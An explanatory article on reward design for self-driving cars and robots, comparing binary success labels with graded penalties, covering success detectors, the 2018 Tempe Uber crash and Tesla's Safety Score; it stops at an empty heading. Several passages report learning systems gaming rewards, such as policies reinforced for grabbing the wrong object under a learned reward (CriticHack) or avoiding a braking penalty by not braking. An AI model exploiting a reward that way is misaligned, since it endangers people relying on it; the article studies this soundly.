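# Graded penalties and binary labels in reward design for autonomous vehicles and robots

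## What a reward function, a graded penalty and a binary label are

A self-driving car or robot that learns its behaviour needs a measure of how well it is doing. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, that measure is the reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of the system's behaviour. Training adjusts the system to increase the total, so whoever writes the rule largely decides what the system learns to do.

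The simplest rules use a binary label, which has two values, such as success or failure, or safe or unsafe. Others use graded penalties, negative rewards whose size depends on how bad the behaviour is, so hard braking receives a small penalty and a collision a large one. Hard braking means deceleration above a stated threshold. It is unpleasant for passengers and sometimes risky, but it is often the right response to danger, so it is difficult to label.

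### From single steps to whole policies

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the standard vocabulary. A policy, written π, is the system's way of choosing an action in each situation. Formally it maps each state (the car's position and speed, say, and the traffic around it) to a probability for every available action. One run of the policy produces a trajectory, written τ, which is the full record of that run, such as one car trip: a state, an action, the next state, and so on to the last state s_T. The reward function R gives a number to each transition in the record, and the sum of those numbers is the return:

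G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 1, …, T − 1

The same policy will produce different trips on different days, because starting points and traffic vary. Its value is therefore the return it earns on average, the expected return:

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

J can't be observed directly, so developers estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns. Many training algorithms give less weight to rewards that arrive later in a run, but Knox and colleagues treat this discounting as an aid to learning and score the trip by the undiscounted sum of its rewards.

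Engineers in motion planning and control theory write the reward function with the sign reversed, call it a cost, and minimise it. A planner that minimises a cost of 100 for a collision and a learner that maximises a reward of −100 for a collision are solving the same problem, so findings about cost functions also apply to reward functions, and vice versa.

In this notation, the simplest binary label is a function that returns a fixed negative number if there is a collision and zero otherwise. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found it in about a dozen of the driving papers they surveyed. Rewards usually combine it with other terms. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for how well driving policies generalise, compares two neural networks with the same architecture but different rewards. The simple reward has terms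 only for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. The complex one adds small terms for comfort, lane alignment, lane centring, speed, reversing and elapsed time, with a coefficient of 0.05 on comfort and 3.0 on collision. Each coefficient multiplies a term that has its own scale, so these two figures alone don't show how many uncomfortable moments equal one crash.

### Three trips under two labels

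Suppose a car makes the same journey three times. On the first trip, it arrives smoothly. On the second, a van pulls out, the car brakes hard, and everyone arrives shaken but unhurt. On the third, the van pulls out and the car hits it without braking. Nearly everybody would rank the trips in that order, from best to worst. The table gives illustrative figures for each trip's return under two possible binary labels and under a set of graded penalties.

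| Trip | "Collision = failure" | "Any violation = failure" | Graded penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth arrival | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrival with one hard brake | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Collision | −1 | −1 | −100 |

With "collision = failure", the smooth trip and the trip with the hard brake earn the same return. A policy that brakes hard at every junction scores as well as one that drives gently, provided neither hits anything, so training doesn't favor either. Knox and colleagues point out more generally that leaving an attribute out of a reward function amounts to indifference about it. Abouelazm and colleagues add two further problems with the collision label: a trip that narrowly avoids a crash scores the same as a safe one, and a bump at walking pace receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed.

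A binary collision label can fail when it is the whole reward. *DriveMind* (2025), which presents a driving system built on vision-language models, includes a baseline that receives −1 for a collision and 0 at every other moment. Trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, that baseline settled on policies that barely move, since a parked car can avoid the penalty. The lack of any reward for progress is at least as much to blame as the label's two values. A designer could add a progress term and keep the binary collision penalty.

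The label "any violation = failure" goes wrong in a more dangerous situation, although it looks stricter. It separates the smooth trip from the other two, but the smooth trip is no longer possible once the van has pulled out. The car can then brake hard or hit the van, and both score −1, so braking gains nothing. If the van might clear the lane in time, braking still scores −1 for sure, while driving on scores −1 only some of the time, so a policy that maximises expected return will drive on.

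Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, considered a car that must stay in the right lane but finds it blocked. Every trip that reaches the destination breaks the rule, so a label that fails any breach fails every useful trip. Their planner computes a level of unsafety from the rule's priority and how long the car breaks it, then picks the trip with the lowest level. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, raised the same problem with a 45 km/h speed limit scored as 0 for compliance and 1 for any breach. Once the car has a good reason to exceed the limit, this score gives no guidance on how far or for how long. They suggest counting the time above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. Their framework has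 no category for situations without an acceptable outcome, so the car must take the least bad option even when every outcome is catastrophic.

A label that is binary at every step can still yield a graded return over a whole trip. For example, adding up a yes-or-no mark for each moment measures the time a car spends above the limit. This helps with speeding but not with the car facing the van. At ten steps a second, two seconds of hard braking would receive twenty marks of −1, while a collision that ends the run on impact would receive only one, so braking would be penalized more than crashing.

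### Order and size

Graded penalties can show which of two outcomes is worse and by how much. The two are easy to confuse because numbers express both, but a designer may be confident that one outcome is worse than another while having little idea how much worse.

When each action has a certain outcome, a planner can choose by ranking the outcomes, without knowing how much worse one is than another. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle and five candidate trajectories. One trajectory ends in a collision and ranks last because collision avoidance is the top priority. Of the others, the one that makes the most progress fails to return to its lane, so it ranks below one that makes similar progress and does return. The vehicle model is deterministic, so each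 trajectory has one outcome and the planner picks the highest-ranked. The choice would be the same with a collision penalty of 5 or 5,000, as long as the collision still ranked last.

Decision theorists call numbers of this kind ordinal utilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an ordinal utility function contains only a ranking, so any other set of numbers that preserves the ranking represents the same preferences.

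Outcomes in traffic are seldom certain. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a car travelling at 15 m/s with a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The car can brake hard, at 4.5 m/s², which is just enough to stop in that distance and rules out a collision, or it can hold its speed and accept a 0.001 probability that someone stumbles into the road and is hit. The probabilities are assumed for the example.

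Two reward functions can rank outcomes in the same order and still make a car behave in opposite ways next to a crowded pavement. Suppose both give 0 for a smooth arrival and −1 for a hard brake, but a collision scores −100 under the lenient function and −10,000 under the severe one. Braking has an expected return of −1 under both. If holding speed carries a 0.1% chance of collision and otherwise ends in a smooth arrival, its expected return is −0.1 under the lenient function and −10 under the severe one. A car that maximises expected return will therefore hold speed under the lenient function and brake under the severe one.

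The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a numerical example of the same reversal. An even chance of 2 or 4 averages 3, which is higher than the 2.5 from an even chance of 0 or 5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second option now comes out ahead. Averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless because they depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Risky choices need cardinal utilities, in which the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order.

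The standard way to measure those gaps also uses gambles, an idea that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Someone might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. If they find a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as attractive as a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. In the driving case, the sure option is a hard brake, and the lottery is between a smooth arrival and a crash. The size of the collision penalty determines how likely a crash must be to justify a hard brake. Multiplying every penalty by ten changes no choice, because only their relative sizes matter.

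Some designers prefer not to set penalty sizes and instead use a strict order, in which collision risk comes first and comfort counts only when collision risk is equal. Under uncertainty, a strict order gives any chance of a collision, however small, more weight than any amount of hard braking. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a vehicle takes on some extra risk as soon as it starts moving, so a car that applied the rule literally could hardly move at all. Wongpiromsarn's remedy is to give each rule a risk measure and a threshold, and to count only the risk above the threshold. In the pavement example, a measure that disregards a one-in-a-thousand chance makes holding speed the best option. A stricter setting rules that out and favours either the full stop or a one-metre swerve, although the priority order of the rules is unchanged. Someone still has to choose the threshold, which plays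 the same role as penalty size in other designs.

Size also matters within a single kind of event. In the pavement example, slowing gently at 1 m/s² lowers the impact speed if the car hits someone, but raises the chance of a collision from 0.001 to 0.01 because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. Wongpiromsarn measures a collision by the square of the impact speed, which gives 225 if the car holds its speed and 175 if it slows. Slowing is worse on average, at 1.75 against 0.225, but better in the worst case, so knowing that a faster impact is worse than a slower one isn't enough to choose between the two actions.

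Penalty sizes can be necessary even when every outcome is certain, because the return adds up the penalties for all events in a trip, and ranking the events does not by itself rank the trips. If a hard brake scores −1 and a collision −10, a trip with eleven hard brakes scores below a trip with one collision, which is presumably not what the designer intended. The number of milder events whose penalties add up to the penalty for one worse event is the reward function's exchange rate. Every sum of graded penalties has one, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

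### The work that graded penalties create

A designer who uses the binary label "collision = failure" has to decide what counts as a collision and how to detect one, but a graded penalty requires the designer to specify much more.

The designer must first choose what to penalise. Knox and colleagues list candidates including collisions, travel time, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience and effects on people outside the car. Published work differs in what it penalises. Abouelazm and colleagues found nine papers that left comfort out of the reward entirely and two that penalised hard braking, which they thought might conflict with safety. The designer must then measure each item chosen, and something that is simple to measure in a simulator may be impractical to measure on a road. Knox and colleagues give the damage from a collision as an example.

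The designer next ranks the rules, though not every pair needs a ranking. Censi and colleagues' rulebooks, which are sets of rules with a priority order, allow some pairs to remain unranked. The designer then sets weights that determine how much each rule counts. Abouelazm and colleagues see no intuitive guidelines for balancing these weights by hand, and Halder and colleagues add that good weights depend heavily on the scenario, so a set that works on a motorway may not suit a car park.

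The designer then has to combine the penalties into one number per step that a system can learn from. Most of the papers in the 2024 review simply add the terms, which gives safety and progress the same weight unless the terms differ in scale. Many driving rewards also include reward shaping, which is extra reward that guides learning but does not represent the designer's goals. Shaping is hard to separate from the terms that do once they are all added together.

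Abouelazm and colleagues found only one framework for checking whether a finished reward function matches what its designer intended, a set of eight sanity checks from Knox and colleagues. A person has to work through the checks by hand, and Abouelazm and colleagues doubted that anyone could do so reliably in a domain as complex as driving.

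## When a success or failure label is enough

A designer who keeps to two values avoids most of that work, and for some tasks the loss is small. Suppose a run earns a reward of 1 at the end if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. The expected return is then

J(π) = 1 · P(success) + 0 · P(failure) = P(success)

so a system that maximises expected return maximises its success rate. Other values would do just as well, provided success gets the higher one. With a for success and b for failure, the expected return is b + (a − b) · P(success), which depends on the policy only through its success rate. Resizing a penalty can't reverse the car's choice here, as it did beside the crowded pavement, because the gaps between outcomes only matter when there are at least three of them.

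However, a binary label treats every failure the same. For example, driving policy A might complete 99.0% of its trips and end the other 1.0% in serious collisions, while policy B completes 98.9% and ends the other 1.1% with a safe stop at the roadside. Training favours A because it scores 0.990 and B scores 0.989. Over a thousand trips, A completes one more trip than B but causes ten serious collisions.

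Giving collisions their own value reverses the order of A and B, and that value needn't be precise. If an arrival still earns 1 and a safe stop 0, but a collision earns −c, A's expected return becomes 0.990 − 0.010c while B's stays at 0.989. B's return is therefore higher whenever c is above 0.1. The designer only has to believe that a collision is worse than a safe stop by more than a tenth of the value of an arrival.

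A binary label does no harm when a task's failures are about equally bad, as when a robot arm either gets a block into a bin or leaves it on the table. The run should also end at failure, because once success is out of reach, every remaining action earns 0 and the policy has no reason to limit the damage. That hardly matters for an arm that a technician is about to reset, but it matters a great deal for a car that is already skidding. Some driving rewards end the simulated run at a collision, but a real crash has an aftermath. Finally, how the robot succeeds should matter little, since an arm that slams a cup onto its coaster earns the same 1 as an arm that sets it down gently.

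A stricter definition of success can relax that last condition. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model at the company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. An espresso run counted as a success only if the robot finished every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee. Human raters judged each run on several measures of quality, and the researchers merged these into one success label. In one test, they counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up, and they laid the shirt out in a way that often made the existing policy fail. After two rounds of training on 600 runs each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This works well when designers know which fault they want to remove, but it gives a neatly folded shirt with its collar facing down the same score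 as a shirt on the floor.

### How time turns a label into a grade

Discounting later rewards turns a success label into a graded reward that is higher for faster success. If each step multiplies the value of a future reward by γ, a number slightly below 1, then success at step T is worth γ^T. With γ = 0.99, success after 100 steps is worth 0.37 and success after 200 steps is worth 0.13. A policy that always succeeds in 200 steps therefore scores below one that takes 100 steps and succeeds only 40% of the time. With γ = 0.999, the faster policy scores higher only if it succeeds more than about 90% of the time. An engineer who picks γ to keep training stable may set this trade-off between speed and reliability without intending to.

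Under a label that gives −1 for a collision, the same discount makes a crash cheaper the later it happens.

Amin and colleagues build their reward function from the success label and add an explicit time penalty. Every step before the last earns −1. The last step earns 0 if the run succeeded and −C_fail if it failed. The return is therefore minus the number of steps before the last, with a further C_fail subtracted if the run failed, so one failure lowers the return as much as C_fail extra steps would. If C_fail were 10,000, a shortcut that saved 500 steps would be worth taking as long as it added less than five percentage points to the failure rate.

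Amin and colleagues describe C_fail only as a large constant that keeps the value of failed runs low. It has to be large because, if it were smaller than the number of steps left, failing at once would score higher than finishing the job. Even with a large constant, a run that is bound to fail scores best if it fails early. That is convenient for a robot arm waiting to be reset, but undesirable in a car.

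The results match what a time penalty should produce. On T-shirts and shorts, the first round of training raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster. After both rounds, it folded about 50% more garments per hour. The robot received no human corrections on this task, so the gain came from reinforcement learning alone. For making espresso and folding more varied laundry, successful runs per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half.

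### Success detectors and progress grades in robotics

Robot manipulation comes closer than driving to meeting the conditions for a binary label. In their paper on *FLORA*, a set of labelling models from Nvidia, Leng, Man and colleagues (2026) note that reinforcement learning for robots often uses only the success or failure of each run. A simulator can report this automatically, but on a real robot a person has to label every run. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the labelling with success detectors.

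Most of these detectors build on a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in both images and text. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds an output that predicts, for each video frame, whether the robot has finished the task. The training target is 1 for the last frame of a demonstration and 0 for every other frame. Operators sometimes leave the camera running after the task is done, so the researchers checked ten recordings from each source to find the real end point. They also gave the rare "finished" frames extra weight, because a detector that always predicted "unfinished" would otherwise be right most of the time.

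*TOPReward* (2026) presents a detector that needs no such training. It asks an off-the-shelf model whether the robot completed the task and turns the probability of a positive answer into a score. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, was 0.965 on 150 successful and 129 failed runs, against 0.930 for Robometer's trained output.

A model that grades progress needs a different training target from a success or failure label. Robometer's progress output learns to predict t/T for frame t of a T-frame demonstration, which assumes that every frame brings the task closer to completion. Failed attempts have no obvious value on this scale. The researchers therefore also train the model to pick the better of two runs, and play parts of demonstrations backwards so that progress falls.

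*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) grades only the end of a run, from 1 for no change relevant to the goal to 5 for meeting every requirement. Robot datasets contain mostly successes, so the paper creates failures by cutting successful videos short or by keeping a video and changing its instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and no success at all if the instruction is to clean the pot. Without these failures, the average error of the paper's smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

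Whether progress grades help a robot learn depends largely on the source of the success label they would replace. Lee and colleagues trained binary, five-level and continuous reward models on three simulated manipulation tasks, then used each to train a policy. The learned binary reward did clearly worst. The two progress rewards did nearly as well as the simulator's own labels, which were also binary. The learned binary reward therefore did worse because it mislabeled outcomes, not because it had only two values. Mistakes probably did less harm to the progress rewards because a wrong grade may be off by only one level, while a wrong binary label is off by the full range of the scale.

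Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks. A person supplied a binary success label in one condition, and a model supplied grades from 1 to 5 in the other two. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Human, success or failure | 75% | 90% |
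| RoboReward, grades 1–5 | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, grades 1–5 | 10% | 45% |

The human label led to the most successes on both tasks. With so few trials, its lead over RoboReward is only suggestive (15 successes to 10 on one task and 18 to 16 on the other), but its lead over the Gemini model is large. A robot can evidently learn at least as well from a reliable binary label as from unreliable grades.

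Grades can still save training time when the success label is just as reliable. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues chose two simulated tasks on which a policy trained on success alone eventually succeeds almost every time. Robometer's rewards made learning two to four times as sample-efficient. On a real arm, less than 45 minutes of training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% with RoboReward. They attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the run early and reinforced the mistake. A person marking success or failure would be unlikely to make that error.

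A better policy is also weak evidence that the grades are right because, as the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out, a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the grades directly by running 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The three best evaluators each gave their highest final score to the most complete run of a task at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would be right less than half the time.

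Grades for individual moments were much less reliable. The best evaluator had an F1 score of 0.37 for spotting moments when a task went backwards. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed setbacks and false alarms. In one video, a robot putting books back knocks the whole shelf over, and two of the nine evaluators shown gave a higher score at the end than before the fall. Misplaced objects were especially hard to catch, because a wrong placement looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction.

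On the same benchmark, TOPReward picked the most complete run less often than chance, despite its high ROC-AUC on another set of videos. The two tests computed its score differently, so the results don't flatly contradict each other, but they show that a success detector's good results on one collection of tasks don't guarantee good results on another.

Liang, Lin and colleagues cite a more worrying result for safety from a real-robot study, in which learned reward models gave too much credit to unsafe behaviour that human evaluators rejected. They also cite an experiment called CriticHack, in which training a policy against a fixed learned reward could increase both the success rate and the number of wrong-object failures.

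### A separate label for catastrophes

A designer can keep a binary label for the worst failures and grade everything else. In *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016), Paul Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In his scheme, every run has an ordinary reward between 0 and 1, and a judge marks the run as catastrophic or not. He then describes a system by its probability of catastrophe and its total reward provided no catastrophe occurs. The aim is to earn as much as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

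Under this scheme, the policy with 1.0% serious collisions ranks below the one with 1.1% safe stops, no matter how many more trips it completes. The ordinary reward can still be graded, with 1 for a smooth arrival, 0.9 for an arrival with one hard brake and 0.3 for a safe stop, for example. Because the catastrophe label is kept out of the reward sum, a series of hard brakes can't add up to something worse than a crash.

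A very large penalty would need one number fewer, but it makes learning harder. *Online Learning 3: Adversarial Bandit Learning with Catastrophes* explains the difficulty in terms of regret, which is how much less reward a learner gets than it would with the best strategy available to it. In standard models of learning from a stream of decisions, regret often grows in proportion to the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. If ordinary rewards run from 0 to 1, a catastrophe that scores −10,000 makes that gap about ten thousand times wider.

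Christiano's judge has no time to review actions while the car is driving, so the learning has to happen beforehand. The judge can mark invented runs as well as real ones. In principle, a developer could search every possible environment for one that leads the system into a catastrophe, add that run to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until the search finds nothing. There are too many environments to do this in practice. Christiano suggests training a second system, an adversary, to look for situations where the first one fails, though he doubts this would be enough by itself.

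Deciding what to label a catastrophe is harder still. Christiano would label a run catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation it could fairly be expected to handle. He also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter on his post objects that no such policy exists if the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, because some environment will produce the bad outcome regardless of the system's actions. Either the scheme has to limit what the environment can do, or the judge has to consider the system's actions.

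Suppose the car passing the crowded pavement holds its speed. A judge who looks only at outcomes would label the run catastrophic if someone stumbled into the road and fine if nobody did, although the car behaved identically. One who looks at decisions would give both runs the same label, but would first have to decide how likely a death must be for holding speed to count as catastrophic. The binary label then depends on a threshold on a graded scale of probability. Designers who limit expected harm instead of forbidding harm also have to choose a number.

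Severity raises the same problem. If a bump at walking pace counts as a catastrophe, the car has to avoid it no matter how much progress and comfort it gives up. If it doesn't, the designer needs a graded penalty for it and a boundary somewhere between a bump and a serious crash. A binary label is also a poor fit for harm that accumulates gradually, and *Low vs High Stakes Alignment*, a set of personal notes on Christiano's scheme, excludes bad results of many small steps. *Online Learning 2* sets out conditions under which a system can learn to avoid catastrophes, but acknowledges that they are hard to meet. One condition is that the learner starts with a partly correct hypothesis about where the catastrophes lie.

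FLORA's reward model gives some idea of how well software can apply such a line today. It grades the whole run and also labels every half-second as normal, suboptimal or a failure. A suboptimal step is clumsy but recoverable. A failure is a major task failure, an unsafe or destructive event, or a step that makes the task impossible to finish, so the same label still covers both a ruined part and a dangerous movement. On 40 runs that human annotators had also labelled, the model found 53.3% of the failure steps, while none of the general-purpose models it was compared with found more than 11.7%. It also marked about 11% of normal steps as failures. The runs averaged about a minute, so at that rate a flawless run of average length would get around 13 false alarms.

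## Deciding what to penalise: hard braking, near misses and collisions

A designer who uses graded penalties must first decide which events to penalise. Collisions are an obvious choice, but they are rare, so many driving rewards also penalise milder events such as hard braking and near misses.

### How hard is hard braking?

Published thresholds for hard braking differ by more than a factor of two. Tesla's Safety Score, which rates how the company's customers drive, counts deceleration above 0.3 g as hard braking, according to Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*. A car braking at 0.3 g loses 6.7 mph in one second. Jalopnik's *Tesla Is Now Ranking Drivers With A 'Safety Score'* quoted the same threshold in 2021, when the score was new.

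A much higher threshold appears in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on a fatal crash involving an Uber test car. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g).

The table compares these thresholds with the full stop beside the crowded pavement. The distances assume constant deceleration and no reaction time.

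| Deceleration | What it marks | Distance to stop from 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²) | Hard braking in Tesla's score | 38 m |
| 0.46 g (4.5 m/s²) | The full stop beside the pavement | 25 m |
| 0.71 g (7 m/s²) | An emergency for Uber's software | 16 m |

Uber's definition also had a limit on jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes. A situation counted as an emergency if avoiding the collision required a jerk above 5 m/s³. At that rate, a car takes 1.4 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 7 m/s².

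### What is a braking penalty for?

A designer might penalise hard braking because it is uncomfortable. Passengers feel a sudden stop even when it prevents a crash, so a comfort penalty should still apply. The penalty should rise smoothly with deceleration, since few passengers could tell 0.29 g from 0.31 g. It needn't apply when a robotaxi is empty. Abouelazm and colleagues note that the prevailing industry standard for comfort measures vibration in passengers' spines and accounts for their age and height, which is impractical for a car whose passengers keep changing. Many driving rewards penalise acceleration or jerk instead.

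Another reason to penalise hard braking is the risk that the vehicle behind will run into the car. Suppose a lorry follows a car at 20 m/s, and the car brakes at 7 m/s² while the lorry can brake at only 6 m/s². The lorry needs almost 5 metres more to stop, plus 20 metres for every second its driver takes to react. A penalty for this risk should depend on how far back the following vehicle is, how fast it is going and how hard it can brake, and it should be zero on an empty road. If the simulator includes realistic following traffic and the reward function already penalises rear-end collisions, the designer may not need a separate braking penalty for this risk.

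Hard braking can also be evidence that the car detected a hazard late. A car travelling at 15 m/s that detects an obstacle 50 metres ahead can stop by braking at 2.25 m/s², which is below Tesla's threshold. If it detects the obstacle only 25 metres ahead, it has to brake at 4.5 m/s². Hard braking is an imperfect proxy for late detection, however, because a car has to brake hard when a van pulls out 25 metres ahead, even if it detects the van immediately.

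A policy can avoid a penalty on hard braking by noticing hazards earlier, but also by not braking. Knox and colleagues connect this kind of problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a proxy stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their example is a reward that penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

Their argument also explains why a comfort penalty is less of a problem. The designer wants comfort, so a policy that gives up a little of something else for a smoother ride may be making a good trade, as long as the penalties are the right sizes. But if a hard-braking penalty is there only to detect late noticing, avoiding a hard brake isn't valuable in itself, because a policy can do so by skipping a necessary stop, without noticing anything sooner.

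A better measure of lateness is the deceleration a car needs to stop in time, regardless of whether it actually brakes. For a stationary obstacle, this is v²/2d, where v is the car's speed and d is its distance from the obstacle. A car travelling at 15 m/s needs 4.5 m/s² if the obstacle is 25 metres away. If it continues at that speed for another second, it needs 11.25 m/s², which is more than most cars can achieve, so braking later increases the penalty. The designer can subtract the deceleration needed when the hazard first came into view, so that the penalty reflects only the car's own delay. That moment is available directly in a simulator, but on a real road someone has to reconstruct it from recordings.

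### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel.

The NTSB found that the car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It switched between labelling her "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not predict where she was going.

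At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that the pedestrian was in the car's path and treated the situation as an emergency. It then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, a delay Uber called action suppression. The operator could end the delay early by taking over. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

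After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. With 0.2 seconds left, braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software started the gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber's rule, much like a binary label, gave no credit for reducing the impact speed of a collision the car could not avoid. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when action suppression began. If the brakes had responded at once, the strongest braking that Uber's limits allowed would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 35 mph. The jerk limit is much of the reason this reduction is so modest. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s³, and with the higher limit the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

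However, Uber's engineers wrote the delay as an explicit rule, so the crash doesn't show how a learned policy behaves when its reward function penalises hard braking. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The system relied on the operator to brake in an emergency but didn't alert her when action suppression began.

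The crash also illustrates how hard braking can be a sign of noticing a hazard late. Uber later simulated it with newer software, which identified the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Stopping in that distance requires braking at about 2.5 m/s², which wouldn't count as hard braking in Tesla's score.

Uber removed action suppression after the crash, and the new software braked hard even when it could only make a collision less severe. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so the finding may not hold on faster roads.

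### Tesla's Safety Score

Tesla uses hard braking to predict collisions. Tesla's *Safety Score* describes a formula, based on more than 26.5 billion miles of driving, that estimates how many collisions a driver would have per million miles. It multiplies a base rate by a factor for each type of behaviour and converts the result into a score from 0 to 100. The factor for hard braking is 1.259 raised to the power of h, the percentage of braking time that counts as hard. If everything else is perfect, the score is approximately

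118.83 − 57.44 × 0.328 × 1.259^h

A driver with no hard braking scores 100. The score falls to about 95 at 1% hard braking and to about 59 at 5%.

Tesla advises drivers to improve their braking figure by slowing down earlier and keeping a safe following distance, so hard braking here is mainly a sign of late reactions. In 2021, InsideEVs reported that Elon Musk had said drivers with a score of 100 would probably be the first to receive a test version of the company's self-driving software, followed by those with 99, 98 and so on. Tesla also uses the score to set monthly insurance premiums outside California.

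Drivers soon reported losing points for sensible stops. The driver in the InsideEVs article had stopped because someone braked hard in front of him. CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Safety Score Algorithm Is Extremely Sensitive* describes how its writer stopped quickly at a yellow light that he might otherwise have run as it turned red, and scored 97 that day instead of 100.

Tesla's rules for version 2.2 exclude braking while the car detects a yellow light. The exemption only works on cars with newer computers, and Tesla warns that the cameras can miss a light in bad weather or when something blocks their view. The rules have no similar exemption for braking when a child runs into the road. A designer who wants to excuse every justified stop needs a reliable way to detect each reason for stopping.

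The same rules define the braking figure as the time spent braking above 0.3 g divided by the time spent braking above 0.1 g, so a driver can improve it by adding moderate braking without reducing hard braking. Version 2.2 caps the figure at 5.2%, and above that level further hard braking adds no penalty.

There is little evidence that the score made anyone drive less safely. CleanTechnica's *Tesla's FSD Safety Score Is Finding Out Who Will Tolerate FSD* (2021) dismisses a warning from Consumer Reports that people would run red lights to protect their scores. Both drivers who lost points had made the stop anyway. Another driver, in CleanTechnica's *I'd Bet Tesla's "Safety Score" Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021), described obsessing over his braking and following distance and believed the score was making drivers safer. These are individual impressions, and settling the question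 would require crash records from before and after drivers began receiving scores.

The score also rates only human driving, as Tesla excludes braking that happens while its driver-assistance features are in control. Drivers who lose points can still decide that a red light matters more than their score, whereas a policy trained on a reward function learns what to do only from that reward.

### Near misses

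If only collisions are penalised, a narrow escape scores the same as a safe trip, so some designers penalise near misses too. The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest vehicle or obstacle, but a small gap is not always dangerous. Two cars five metres apart in a slow queue may be safe.

Abouelazm and colleagues prefer time to collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car is 20 metres behind another and both travel at the same speed, they will never collide and the TTC is infinite. If the gap is closing at 10 m/s, the TTC is two seconds. The reward term then takes the form

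r = f(TTC) if TTC < t, and 0 otherwise

where t is the threshold below which the designer considers a situation risky. The function f can be a fixed penalty, which makes the term a binary label for near misses, or it can grow as the TTC shrinks, in proportion to 1/TTC.

TTC assumes that both vehicles keep their current speeds, so it ignores braking already under way. If a car brakes steadily at 4.5 m/s² and stops half a metre short of an obstacle, its TTC still falls to about half a second on the way. If it stops even closer, 1/TTC can become extremely large.

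In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) subtract a safety buffer from the gap and pass the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps the penalty within fixed limits however small the time to collision (TTC) becomes.

A near-miss penalty is also partly a proxy for collision risk. Close passes frighten people, which is a harm in itself, but the main reason to penalise them is that similar passes sometimes end in collisions. A policy would eventually learn to avoid close passes from the collision penalty alone, but it might need a very large number of simulated trips.

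### How bad is a collision?

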